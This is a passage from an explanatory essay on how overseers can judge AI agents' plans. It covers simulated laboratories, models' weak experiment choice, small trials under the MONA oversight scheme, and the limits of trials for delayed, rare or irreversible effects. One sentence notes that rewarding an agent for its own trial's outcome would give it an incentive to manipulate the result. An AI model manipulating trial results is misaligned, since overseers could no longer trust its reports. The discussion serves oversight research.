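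Language models simulated a laboratory much less reliably without these programs. When Wan and Zhu repeated requests that the laboratories had made, the answers of a model that saw only a description of the task differed from the recorded results 41% of the time. The rate fell to 14% when the model was given the raw records, and was only 2% for the digital copy. An evaluator who asks a chatbot what an experiment would show may therefore get a plausible but wrong answer.

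The copies can also predict some results that they do not contain. For three tasks, Wan and Zhu hid some recorded conditions and rebuilt the copies without them. The rebuilt copies predicted the hidden readings with a median error of 2.47%. When neither the records nor the scientific literature gives a basis for an answer, the copy does not invent a number but marks the result as a limit of the simulation, which warns users not to treat it as evidence about the real laboratory.

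These copies include what the laboratory discovered later, which helps keep their results consistent with the true explanation. No such record exists for an untried plan. A copy built only from the records available at the time might reproduce a mistake that the laboratory had not yet noticed.

Someone with a good copy may still choose the wrong experiments to run on it. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 45.0 out of 100, while experiments chosen from the laboratories' own records led to an average score of 97.8. Claude Opus 5.5's most common bad decision was to accept an explanation without a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. In one task, a protein reading came from soap in the liquid around some cells, not from the cells. Repeating the measurement on the same mixture would give the same misleading reading, but measuring the liquid without any cells would reveal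 the source. The models still needed experiments, since neither Opus 5.5 nor a DeepSeek model passed a single task without a budget for them.

A physical trial can reveal a false belief that nobody thought to question. The householder could time how long the house takes to warm up at each thermostat setting, starting from the same temperature. The test is easy and reversible, and the two theories predict different results. Small trials can also improve an overseer's foresight without giving the agent direct outcome feedback. The overseer can choose the trials, use the results to learn how the environment works, and then judge the agent's actions by prediction, as MONA requires. Rewarding the agent for how its own trial turned out would restore its incentive to manipulate the result.

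### Effects that come late or cannot be undone

A successful trial gives little evidence about effects that appear after it ends. In the beer game, a two-week trial of ordering more would end before any of the extra beer arrived. The player would see that the shortage had not improved and might order even more.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a plan has a 1% chance of causing serious damage each time, 50 independent trials would have about a 61% chance of causing none:

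0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

The evaluator would need about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. If the damage were serious and permanent each time, that many trials could do more harm than the plan would do good.

Some effects appear only at full scale. Suppose someone had tried better medical care in one village of Dörner's simulated Tanaland. The village's growing population might have avoided hunger by getting food from neighbouring villages. The same policy across the whole region could still have led to famine, because no neighbours would have had food to spare.

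Running one trial can also prevent another. In some of Wan and Zhu's tasks, the laboratory has only a small amount of a material and cannot recover it after an experiment, so a badly chosen trial may leave too little for the one that would have answered the question. In other tasks, the correct conclusion is that the question cannot be answered within the budget. An evaluator with a similar budget would have to decide without knowing the answer.

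A full trial of an irreversible action, such as releasing an altered gene into an ecosystem, may be no different from carrying out the plan. Researchers can first test the gene in a sealed enclosure, but they have to choose which species and conditions to include. If they leave out an insect because they don't realise it matters, the trial won't test how that insect affects the outcome.
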